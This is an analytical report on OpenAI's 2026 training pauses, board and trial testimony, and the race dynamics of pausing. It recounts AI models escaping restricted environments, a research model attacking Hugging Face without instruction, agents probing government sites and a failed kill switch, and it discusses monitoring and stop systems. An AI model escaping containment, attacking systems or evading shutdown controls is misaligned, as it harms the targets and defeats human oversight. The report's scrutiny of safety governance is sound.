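OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause, but its wording on 18 August implies that the pause was already over. If so, it began by 4 August. OpenAI didn't conclude until the night of 6 August that Astra might be "Critical", the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. So the framework's rule on Critical models probably didn't start the pause, although Fortune's report linked the two.

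OpenAI's explanations differ in emphasis. It told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. OpenAI wrote in a 1 September post that it had paused certain training after the attack to harden its training systems. The September explanation fits the dates better. It also suggests that somebody chose to pause the training, since no rule in the framework clearly required it at that point.

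### The Astra finding

OpenAI acted much faster on Astra than it had on the warnings in June. Staff tested the model over a few days in early August, and the company combined the results with expert assessments. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day.

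OpenAI's rule for Critical models requires it to halt all development until it has specified safeguards, but it paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development. OpenAI could defend the partial pause by arguing that it had been unable to rule out a Critical ability but had not found one. It could also argue that it specified the safeguards by listing its new controls in the same announcement, so any halt would have ended the day it began.

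By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI formally rated it Critical. But four days earlier, the company had restarted its largest RL run, which was for future versions of Astra. As far as OpenAI's posts show, a formal Critical rating never coincided with a general halt to Astra's development.

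Another model may have warranted a Critical rating before Astra. In July, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) suggested that OpenAI had already passed its own red lines. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told it to attack the company. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, and its posts in August and on 1 September include no rating for the research model.

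OpenAI never planned to release the research model, but that doesn't exempt it from the rule. The company could argue, perhaps rightly, that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened enough target to meet the definition. But the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) exists to make that sort of judgement, and there is no public sign that it considered the question.

### What it took to restart, and what it cost

On 18 August OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest RL run. It restarted the run ten days later. When it explained the decision on 1 September, it said it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not publish a standard that the evidence had to meet or name anyone who judged it.

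It did publish some test results that day. In one test, researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation behind the July attack and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the attack, tried to do so in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say in the post how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 1,200 agents, roughly the number that had exchanged messages before the attack, that would be about 35. The results also describe Astra before the restarted run, and further RL could change its behavior.

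It isn't clear whether OpenAI halted the run or postponed its start. In August the company called the run "planned", which suggests that it hadn't begun, but in September it said it had "restarted" the run. Halting a run already under way would be stronger evidence of restraint, because the company would have more to lose.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and RL needs a lot of it. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing power the monitoring uses overall.

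The earlier example of 100,000 chips, which cost $144 million a month, gives the scale. Suppose an RL run uses them all and 70% of the money goes on inference. Monitoring all of the inference would add

$144 million × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ $20 million.

On these figures, monitoring the run for seven months would cost OpenAI as much as leaving the chips idle for one month. Continuous monitoring is therefore much cheaper than a long pause, if it works well enough to replace one.

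The restrictions also forced OpenAI to choose which research to delay. It moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so other projects stayed on hold longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company limited access to the strongest hacking abilities and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Demand was so heavy that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Anyone who wanted to hold back training for safety reasons could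 now also point out that OpenAI needed the chips to serve customers.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, another research model escaped a restricted training environment. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

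OpenAI later dated its second pause from 20 September to 1 October. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI may have stopped some work on the 20th and the rest on the 25th, or the AP may have mistaken the announcement for the decision. If OpenAI's dates are right, it stopped training on the day of the escape and told the public five days later.

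OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. Three days before restarting, it published guidelines that call for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It hasn't published such documentation for its own restart, so outsiders can't tell whether the leaders who would have a veto under the guidelines reviewed it.

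The public learned of the restart about three weeks late. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed RL and internal use of its most advanced models and had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Until then, OpenAI's public statements had suggested that training was still on hold.

The ban on internet access is clearer than the condition OpenAI set in August. An auditor could check whether a training system is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model is aligned well enough.

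### Faster ways to stop a model

In November, OpenAI described a new stop system in *Control Room*. It tracks all research jobs that run a model and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. This looks like a sensible response to a kill switch that failed two months earlier.

But a faster switch would have made little difference in the summer, when OpenAI spent 23 days noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. The alarm procedure it announced in August, which sets a 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm, does more to shorten that delay. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, so with Control Room the whole process should take about an hour.

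The procedure also changes what staff have to prove. On 27 June the responders knew the activity was real but judged that they didn't need to stop the test. Under the August rule, if the monitoring system had classed the activity as a likely breach of a critical boundary, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false.

### Who gave the orders?

On paper, the SAG makes the finding, Sam Altman or his designee decides, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that any of them ordered a particular step.

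| Date (2026) | Decision | Who made it, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the hacking test continue | On-call staff advised it | Who accepted the advice, and who could have overruled it |
| 7 July | Resume hacking tests | Nobody named | Whether anyone who knew about the message board took part |
| By 4 August, probably | Pause some RL for two weeks | Nobody named | The exact dates and who chose two weeks |
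| 6 August | Conclude that Astra might be Critical | "Us" | Whether the SAG made the finding |
| 28 August | Restart the largest RL run | Nobody named | Who judged the evidence, and by what standard |
| 1–3 September | Rate Astra Critical, then release it | Nobody named | What the SAG recommended and whether the SSC reviewed it |
| 20 September | Pause training again | Nobody named | Which work stopped at once, and on whose order |
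| 1 October | Resume training | Nobody named | Whether anyone reviewed a safety case |

The evidence is weakest for the SSC's role. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the July attack, but that oversight came after the attack. The committee might have delayed Astra's release, since it has power over releases and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified under oath in May about earlier delays. But he testified before any of these pauses, so his testimony doesn't establish what the committee did later.

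The SAG very probably had a part in the Astra finding, because that is its job under the framework. If the two-week pause began before the finding, it is much harder to guess whether the group had any role in the pause.

Altman bears formal responsibility for the decision on Astra's safeguards, even if he delegated it. He has also talked publicly and privately about the pace of development, and in September he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. But this doesn't prove that he ordered the earlier pauses. Greg Brockman, who was reportedly running the company day to day by late August, may have had as much say. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on 18 August. He is one of the two people who divide up OpenAI's research computing, so he was well placed to stop the runs, but he may only have been the person best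 able to explain them.

The pauses interrupted the work of many teams, so someone senior must at least have agreed to them. Without knowing who it was, outsiders can't tell whether the decisions depended on a particular executive, who may later leave or lose an argument, or on a procedure that would produce the same result under someone else.

### Did the system work?

OpenAI presents the pauses as evidence that it will slow down when its protections fall behind its models. It also points to June 2025, when it added safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* treats that episode as a precedent for the framework "biting", but adds that the real test is whether the framework holds under commercial pressure.

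This view has some merit. OpenAI delayed a valuable model, disclosed an embarrassing incident in detail and kept its largest run on hold for weeks. It also improved after letting the June warning pass. In September, it apparently stopped training on the day a model escaped.

The coalition Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI's protections for Astra were "improvised at the moment of need", because the company rated the model Critical before updating its framework. The coalition credits OpenAI with recognising the problem in August but argues that a safety policy should be ready before a serious incident.

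OpenAI had 16 months to prepare between publishing the framework and the Astra finding, and its staff had seen agents breaking their restrictions since May. Improvising isn't always a fault, since nobody could have planned for every way a model might misbehave, but the September escape strengthens the criticism that OpenAI improvised. In August OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that a single compromise wouldn't give a model internet access. Either those controls failed within weeks or OpenAI hadn't yet applied them to the model that escaped.

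Both broad pauses came after a model had escaped. When OpenAI had only test results, as with Astra in early August, it held back the work that failed its new security requirements and let the rest continue. These events are good evidence that OpenAI will stop training after an accident, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because of a forecast or a worrying test alone.

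## What do testimony, leaks and resignations show about past decisions?

OpenAI explained its pauses without naming the people who ordered them. Witnesses and former employees, some under oath, have named people. But most of what they describe concerns a model's release, and only a few accounts cover its training.

### What OpenAI's directors learned late

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later gave sworn accounts in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

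Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She testified that the board learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. She had made the same claim on a podcast in 2024, adding that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well these were working (Engadget, *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*). OpenAI replied at the time that it was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. McCauley also testified at the trial, by video deposition, that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

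Both women were defending their own votes, and Toner had also quarreled with Altman over a paper she published in October 2023 that praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman discussed removing her from the board with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director. But neither woman seems to have stood to gain financially from Altman's dismissal, and he had much more at stake. The Mendocino Voice reported that, under oath, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

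OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model whose main training had ended months earlier, so managers' failure to tell the board about its release doesn't prove that directors were unaware of training runs. Managers who didn't mention a public launch were arguably unlikely to mention the start of a run. But OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a minor research preview, while a run costing tens of millions of dollars would probably have come up when the board discussed the budget. No director seems to have testified about whether the board knew of a particular run before it started.

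Even a fully informed board would have struggled to judge a decision to train a model. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

### The disputed approvals

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. At least three of the complaints against Altman and the two companies concern this board.

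The first dates from the winter of 2022, when Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Hagey relied on insiders, but the claim is unusually easy to check because it concerns whether the joint board approved specific enhancements. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the approvals were about what to do with an existing model.

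Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. He had the story second-hand and was a harsh critic of OpenAI. Microsoft, the company with the most reason to deny the story, did so at first, but then investigated and confirmed that it had used the model in India. The case shows that a partner could test an unreleased model on the public without the required review, but it does not show who had approved the model's training.

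The third complaint concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the joint board, and that this was untrue. She had checked with Jason Kwon, one of the company's top lawyers. Futurism's *Under Oath* stresses that she was speaking under threat of perjury. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but in testimony reposted by TechYes she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

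Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that no board should tolerate such conduct. Schizer's answer is therefore not evidence of what happened, and this testimony doesn't establish whether the model skipped the review.

### Sutskever's memo

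Sutskever also accused Altman of lying about GPT-4 Turbo, but he isn't an independent witness, since he wanted the board to dismiss Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn evidence of 1 October 2025. In 2023 the independent directors asked him for screenshots to support his complaints, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

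Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the joint board or whether Altman had wanted it to. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He fully believed Murati at the time, and has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo therefore doesn't independently corroborate Murati's testimony on this point.

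Two other parts of the memo are more closely related to training. In one, Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The other concerns the years before Dario Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, when he wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. Whoever runs research has a large say in what the company trains, but these were quarrels about rank, and in the public excerpts Sutskever doesn't connect them with the approval or refusal of any training run.

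The deposition also describes talks about merging OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have changed who made these decisions at both companies. OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed the merger on the weekend after the dismissal, with Anthropic taking over the leadership, but the talks soon collapsed over practical obstacles. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more open to the merger than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner publicly called this part of his testimony false, as Marketing AI Institute reported, and denied having arranged the call with Anthropic. Their conflicting recollections alone don't reliably show who proposed what.

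Sutskever has conflicting interests. He runs his own AI company, but he still holds a stake in OpenAI that has gained value since he left, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees. He said the board rushed Altman's dismissal because it was inexperienced, which helps OpenAI's case. He was one of the directors and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the claim also reflects badly on him, which makes it more believable.

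### What the law firm found

After Altman returned, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had dismissed him because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances or "the pace of development".

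If that is right, OpenAI's board did not dismiss Sam Altman to stop a training run, though many people thought at the time that it had. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in The Information that the dismissal followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Days later, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a potentially dangerous discovery, known as Q*. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and had not seen the letter. The Verge then quoted a source who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

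The law firm's finding deserves some caution because OpenAI didn't publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence. The two directors on the committee had also joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had reason to want the matter closed. Still, the finding fits what Toner has said. Her main complaint was that directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and a board might dismiss a chief executive for that without believing that any particular model was dangerous.

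The trial didn't settle whether Altman misled his directors. The jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, which the judge adopted in dismissing Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk also had an interest in the outcome beyond the charity, because a victory would have held back a competitor to his own AI company, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* pointed out.

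### The accounts of 2024

Three former employees became the best-known critics of OpenAI in 2024, and each was complaining about something different.

Jan Leike's complaint was the most closely related to training, because it concerned the computing power promised to OpenAI's superalignment team. When he resigned in May, he said that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune (2024) reported that he had concluded management never meant to provide the promised computing power. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, so he was criticising a company he was about to compete with. Brockman replied, on behalf of himself and Altman, with a long post about OpenAI's overall strategy. Leike objected to how OpenAI divided its computing power, but he didn't claim that he had tried to stop a training run and been overruled.

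William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had gone through long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony was about internal security, but the risk of theft also matters to anyone deciding whether to train a model. He is a better witness than most because he described access that he had himself. The day before he testified, OpenAI announced that it would tighten access to information inside the company, which suggests that it also saw room for improvement.

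Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His reason concerned future decisions more than past ones. His clearest contribution was to expose the terms on which people left. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox published documents that supported the story. Altman apologised, said he hadn't known about the terms, and dropped them.

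These agreements limit what anyone can infer from silence. Until May 2024, a researcher who had seen OpenAI start a reckless training run had a strong financial reason not to mention it.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter describes why insiders don't speak out but doesn't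 report any decisions about models.

The most specific leak of that year was about the release of GPT-4o, which had already been trained. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date in May. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed source said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Staff had also received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but insisted that it hadn't cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

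Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to testify before the jury in 2026. She had belonged to OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, until the company dissolved it in late 2024. About half of the team left instead of taking other jobs at OpenAI, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Some of Campbell's evidence was unhelpful to Musk. She had signed the letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft and care less about safety. She also thought that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Her testimony is good evidence about the safety work that OpenAI stopped funding, but she didn't suggest that her team had ever had a say over training.

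### The resignations of 2026

The people who left in 2026 included some who had worked on training itself, but they were less specific than the critics of 2024.

In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he gave no example. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, which is unrelated to training.

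Jacob Coxon was better placed, having researched how to train models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he left in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were going ahead anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be.

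Hubinger and Marks spoke against their own interests, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, so there is little reason to doubt their sincerity. If Marks is right about senior staff, Anthropic's leaders don't think the danger is negligible when they start training runs. But Hubinger, Marks and Coxon didn't describe a meeting, a date or a run that somebody should have refused.

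David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, wrote that its culture was "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, which is that OpenAI looks for problems after launching a product and then improves its guardrails. He says this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Robinson had led the writing of launch reports, so his experience was with releases, but he extended the argument to the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of internal tests. His essay is strong evidence of how the work felt to someone who did it for three and a half years, but much weaker evidence about who approved what.

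### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's account of its restraint is also about a release. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's leaders later said they hadn't wanted to speed up a race. The account makes Anthropic look good, but it dates from within a year of the events, and the company did give up a chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. However, it had already trained the model, and its staff were using it.

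The most detailed leak from Google concerns its chatbot Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees had called Bard a liar and begged the company not to launch it, and that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible-innovation team, had overruled a risk evaluation by her own staff. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior managers, who made the decision. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. If Bloomberg's and Gennai's accounts are both accurate, the reviewers could only advise, and executives above Gennai chose to launch.

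The clearest document about a training decision at any of these companies comes from Meta. Authors sued Meta over its use of pirated books, and the court unsealed internal messages in January 2025. According to one message, Meta's AI team had approval to train on LibGen, a large pirate library, after an "escalation to MZ" (Mark Zuckerberg). Zuckerberg said in his deposition that he hadn't really heard of LibGen, which is hard to reconcile with the message unless colleagues asked him about the issue in general terms. Meta argued that training on the books was fair use, and won that case in June 2025. So Meta employees did take at least one question about training, a question of legal risk, to the top of the company.

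A lawsuit by book authors against Anthropic produced similar evidence. In a June 2025 ruling, the judge named the co-founder who downloaded pirated books in 2021 and quoted Dario Amodei on wanting to avoid the "slog" of licensing books.

Less has come out about xAI, and most of it comes from unnamed people. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that Musk was actively trying to make the company's Grok models "more unhinged". If true, the owner was setting a goal for the later stages of training, but one disgruntled person could easily exaggerate this. Musk is a better source on the company's incentives. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the profit motive threatens safety at xAI too, he agreed that it is an issue everywhere, according to Robertson, another Verge reporter at the trial.

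### How much of this concerns the start of a run?

| Episode | Stage | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Board learns of ChatGPT late (2022) | Release | Sworn testimony |
| Disputed GPT-4 approvals (2022) | Release | Insiders' accounts in a book |
| GPT-4 test in India (2022) | Release to a small public | Microsoft's confirmation |
| First Claude held back (2022) | Release | Company document |
| Google launches Bard (2023) | Release | Leaked messages and a partial confirmation |
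| GPT-4 Turbo and the joint board (2023) | Release | Sworn testimony of one direct witness |
| Altman's dismissal (2023) | Control of the company | Law firm's summary and sworn testimony |
| Shortage of chips for superalignment (2023–24) | Training: computing power | Leike and unnamed colleagues |
| Access to GPT-4's weights (before 2024) | Internal security | Testimony to the Senate |
| GPT-4o tested in a week (2024) | Release | Unnamed staff and a partial admission |
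| Meta's use of LibGen | Training: choice of data | Internal message unsealed by a court |
| Coxon's resignation (2026) | Training in general | Two colleagues still at Anthropic |

None of these accounts describes anyone approving the launch of a frontier pre-training run or trying to refuse it. The two most directly relevant to training are about chips and data, which companies decide on before the launch.

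Outsiders know when training runs actually started mostly from OpenAI's announcements. In May 2024 the company announced both that it was training a successor to GPT-4 and that its board was forming the Safety and Security Committee, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* reported. The new committee therefore could not have advised on whether to start that run. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, according to Nolan. OpenAI let its largest RL run go ahead on the same date. If this was the same run, the word "begun" suggests that OpenAI had postponed the run's start that summer rather than halted it midway.

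Leaks tend to be about releases rather than training runs, partly because releases are public. An employee who thinks a launch was reckless can point to an event that reporters already want to know about, whereas a training run starts without any public sign. Safety staff, who make up most of the people who resign in protest, have also spent much of their time preparing models for launch. If a researcher did talk a manager out of a dangerous run, the project would never happen, so there would be little to leak.

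What the sworn evidence covers also depends on what each lawsuit is about. Musk's case was about a charity, so lawyers asked what the directors knew and who profited. The authors' cases were about books, so the messages disclosed in them were about training data. California's suit against OpenAI is partly about training itself. If it reaches depositions, lawyers will have a reason to ask who approved a particular run and what that person had been told.

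## How do competitors affect the decision to train or pause?

A company that pauses its own training can't make anyone else pause. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withdrawing a promise to stop, and OpenAI now gives it as a reason for common rules.

The argument is about safety as well as money. If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one ends up with the most capable models, which have weaker protections. The careful company also loses the frontier models it needs for safety research. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

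### A two-company example

Suppose company A is careful and company B is less careful. Each can continue training or pause. The figures are invented and give the chance of a catastrophe in each case.

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 10% | 6% |
| A pauses | 12% | 3% |

If A cares only about safety, it should do whatever B does. If A doesn't know what B will do, it faces a risk of 12 − 9p points by pausing and 10 − 4p by continuing, where p is the chance that B pauses. These are equal when p is 0.4, so A should pause if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to pause. Learning more about B can therefore change A's decision even when A has learned nothing new about its own model.

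If B cares only about safety, it should pause regardless of what A does, because the risk is always lower when B stays out. But few companies think of themselves as B. If both believe they are A, and neither trusts the other to stop, both continue training.

Money makes this worse. Suppose each company values being the only one to continue as much as a 10-point cut in the risk, and dislikes being left behind as much as a 10-point rise. Each then does best by continuing, whatever the other does, so both face a 10% risk although they would prefer 3%.

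The safety argument against pausing alone depends on a lone pause raising the risk from 10% to 12%. If B would rush less once A stopped pressuring it, a lone pause might instead lower the risk to 8%, and A should pause even if B does not. Dario Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which supports the lower figure. The argument is also much stronger against long pauses than short ones, because a company that is four months ahead and pauses for one month is still ahead.

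### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before the safeguards were ready.

The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader exception in the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the American government to act.

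From then on the pledge depended on competitors, but many people kept reading it as unconditional, and Anthropic didn't correct them. The company's summary of the October 2024 revision still referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, described the old commitments as "implied".

Anthropic removed the language on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, so one company's restraint may achieve little or even backfire. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Karnofsky added that sufficient regulation looked unlikely and that no one could yet meet the highest standard of security. Anthropic kept the protections it already had but moved stronger ones, such as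 security against theft by hostile states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had required the company to pause. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others moved ahead without safeguards, hadn't yet arisen.

Anthropic's old and new policies both make its restraint depend on its rivals, but the old one favoured pausing when Anthropic was unsure about them, and the new one favours going ahead. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if it found a careless rival. Under the new one, it starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if it finds that its rivals are careful or far behind.

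Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying the next release. They also worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it. Amodei has since published principles for legislation, which partly answers this last complaint.

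They still prefer the new policy to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would have either fallen behind when it had to pause or used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. The complaint about trust is harder to answer, because Anthropic's rivals have seen it withdraw a promise that might have put the company at a disadvantage, and they have reason to trust its next promise less.

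### Marginal risk

Anthropic may now justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk that already exists. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and trust must approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar provision. It lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

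Each company can be right that its own model adds no risk, and the result can still be bad. Suppose five companies offer models that could help a terrorist build a weapon, and the terrorist needs only one. The chance of an attack is 10% as long as any of the five is available. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 10%, so each company's marginal risk is zero, even though the five models together create the entire risk. The first company to offer such a model can't make this argument unless it predicts that others will soon follow.

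Marginal risk is also a weaker excuse for training than for release. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of letting a thief copy its weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%,

and with only four companies it falls to 18.5%. The fifth company adds about four points, which is most of its own 5%. A rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own weights harmless, or stop its own model from escaping.

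### Three promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that apply only if its competitors are in a certain position.

| Anthropic's name for the scenario | When it applies | Must Anthropic delay? | What it needs to know about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | What each rival is training and how capable the result will be |
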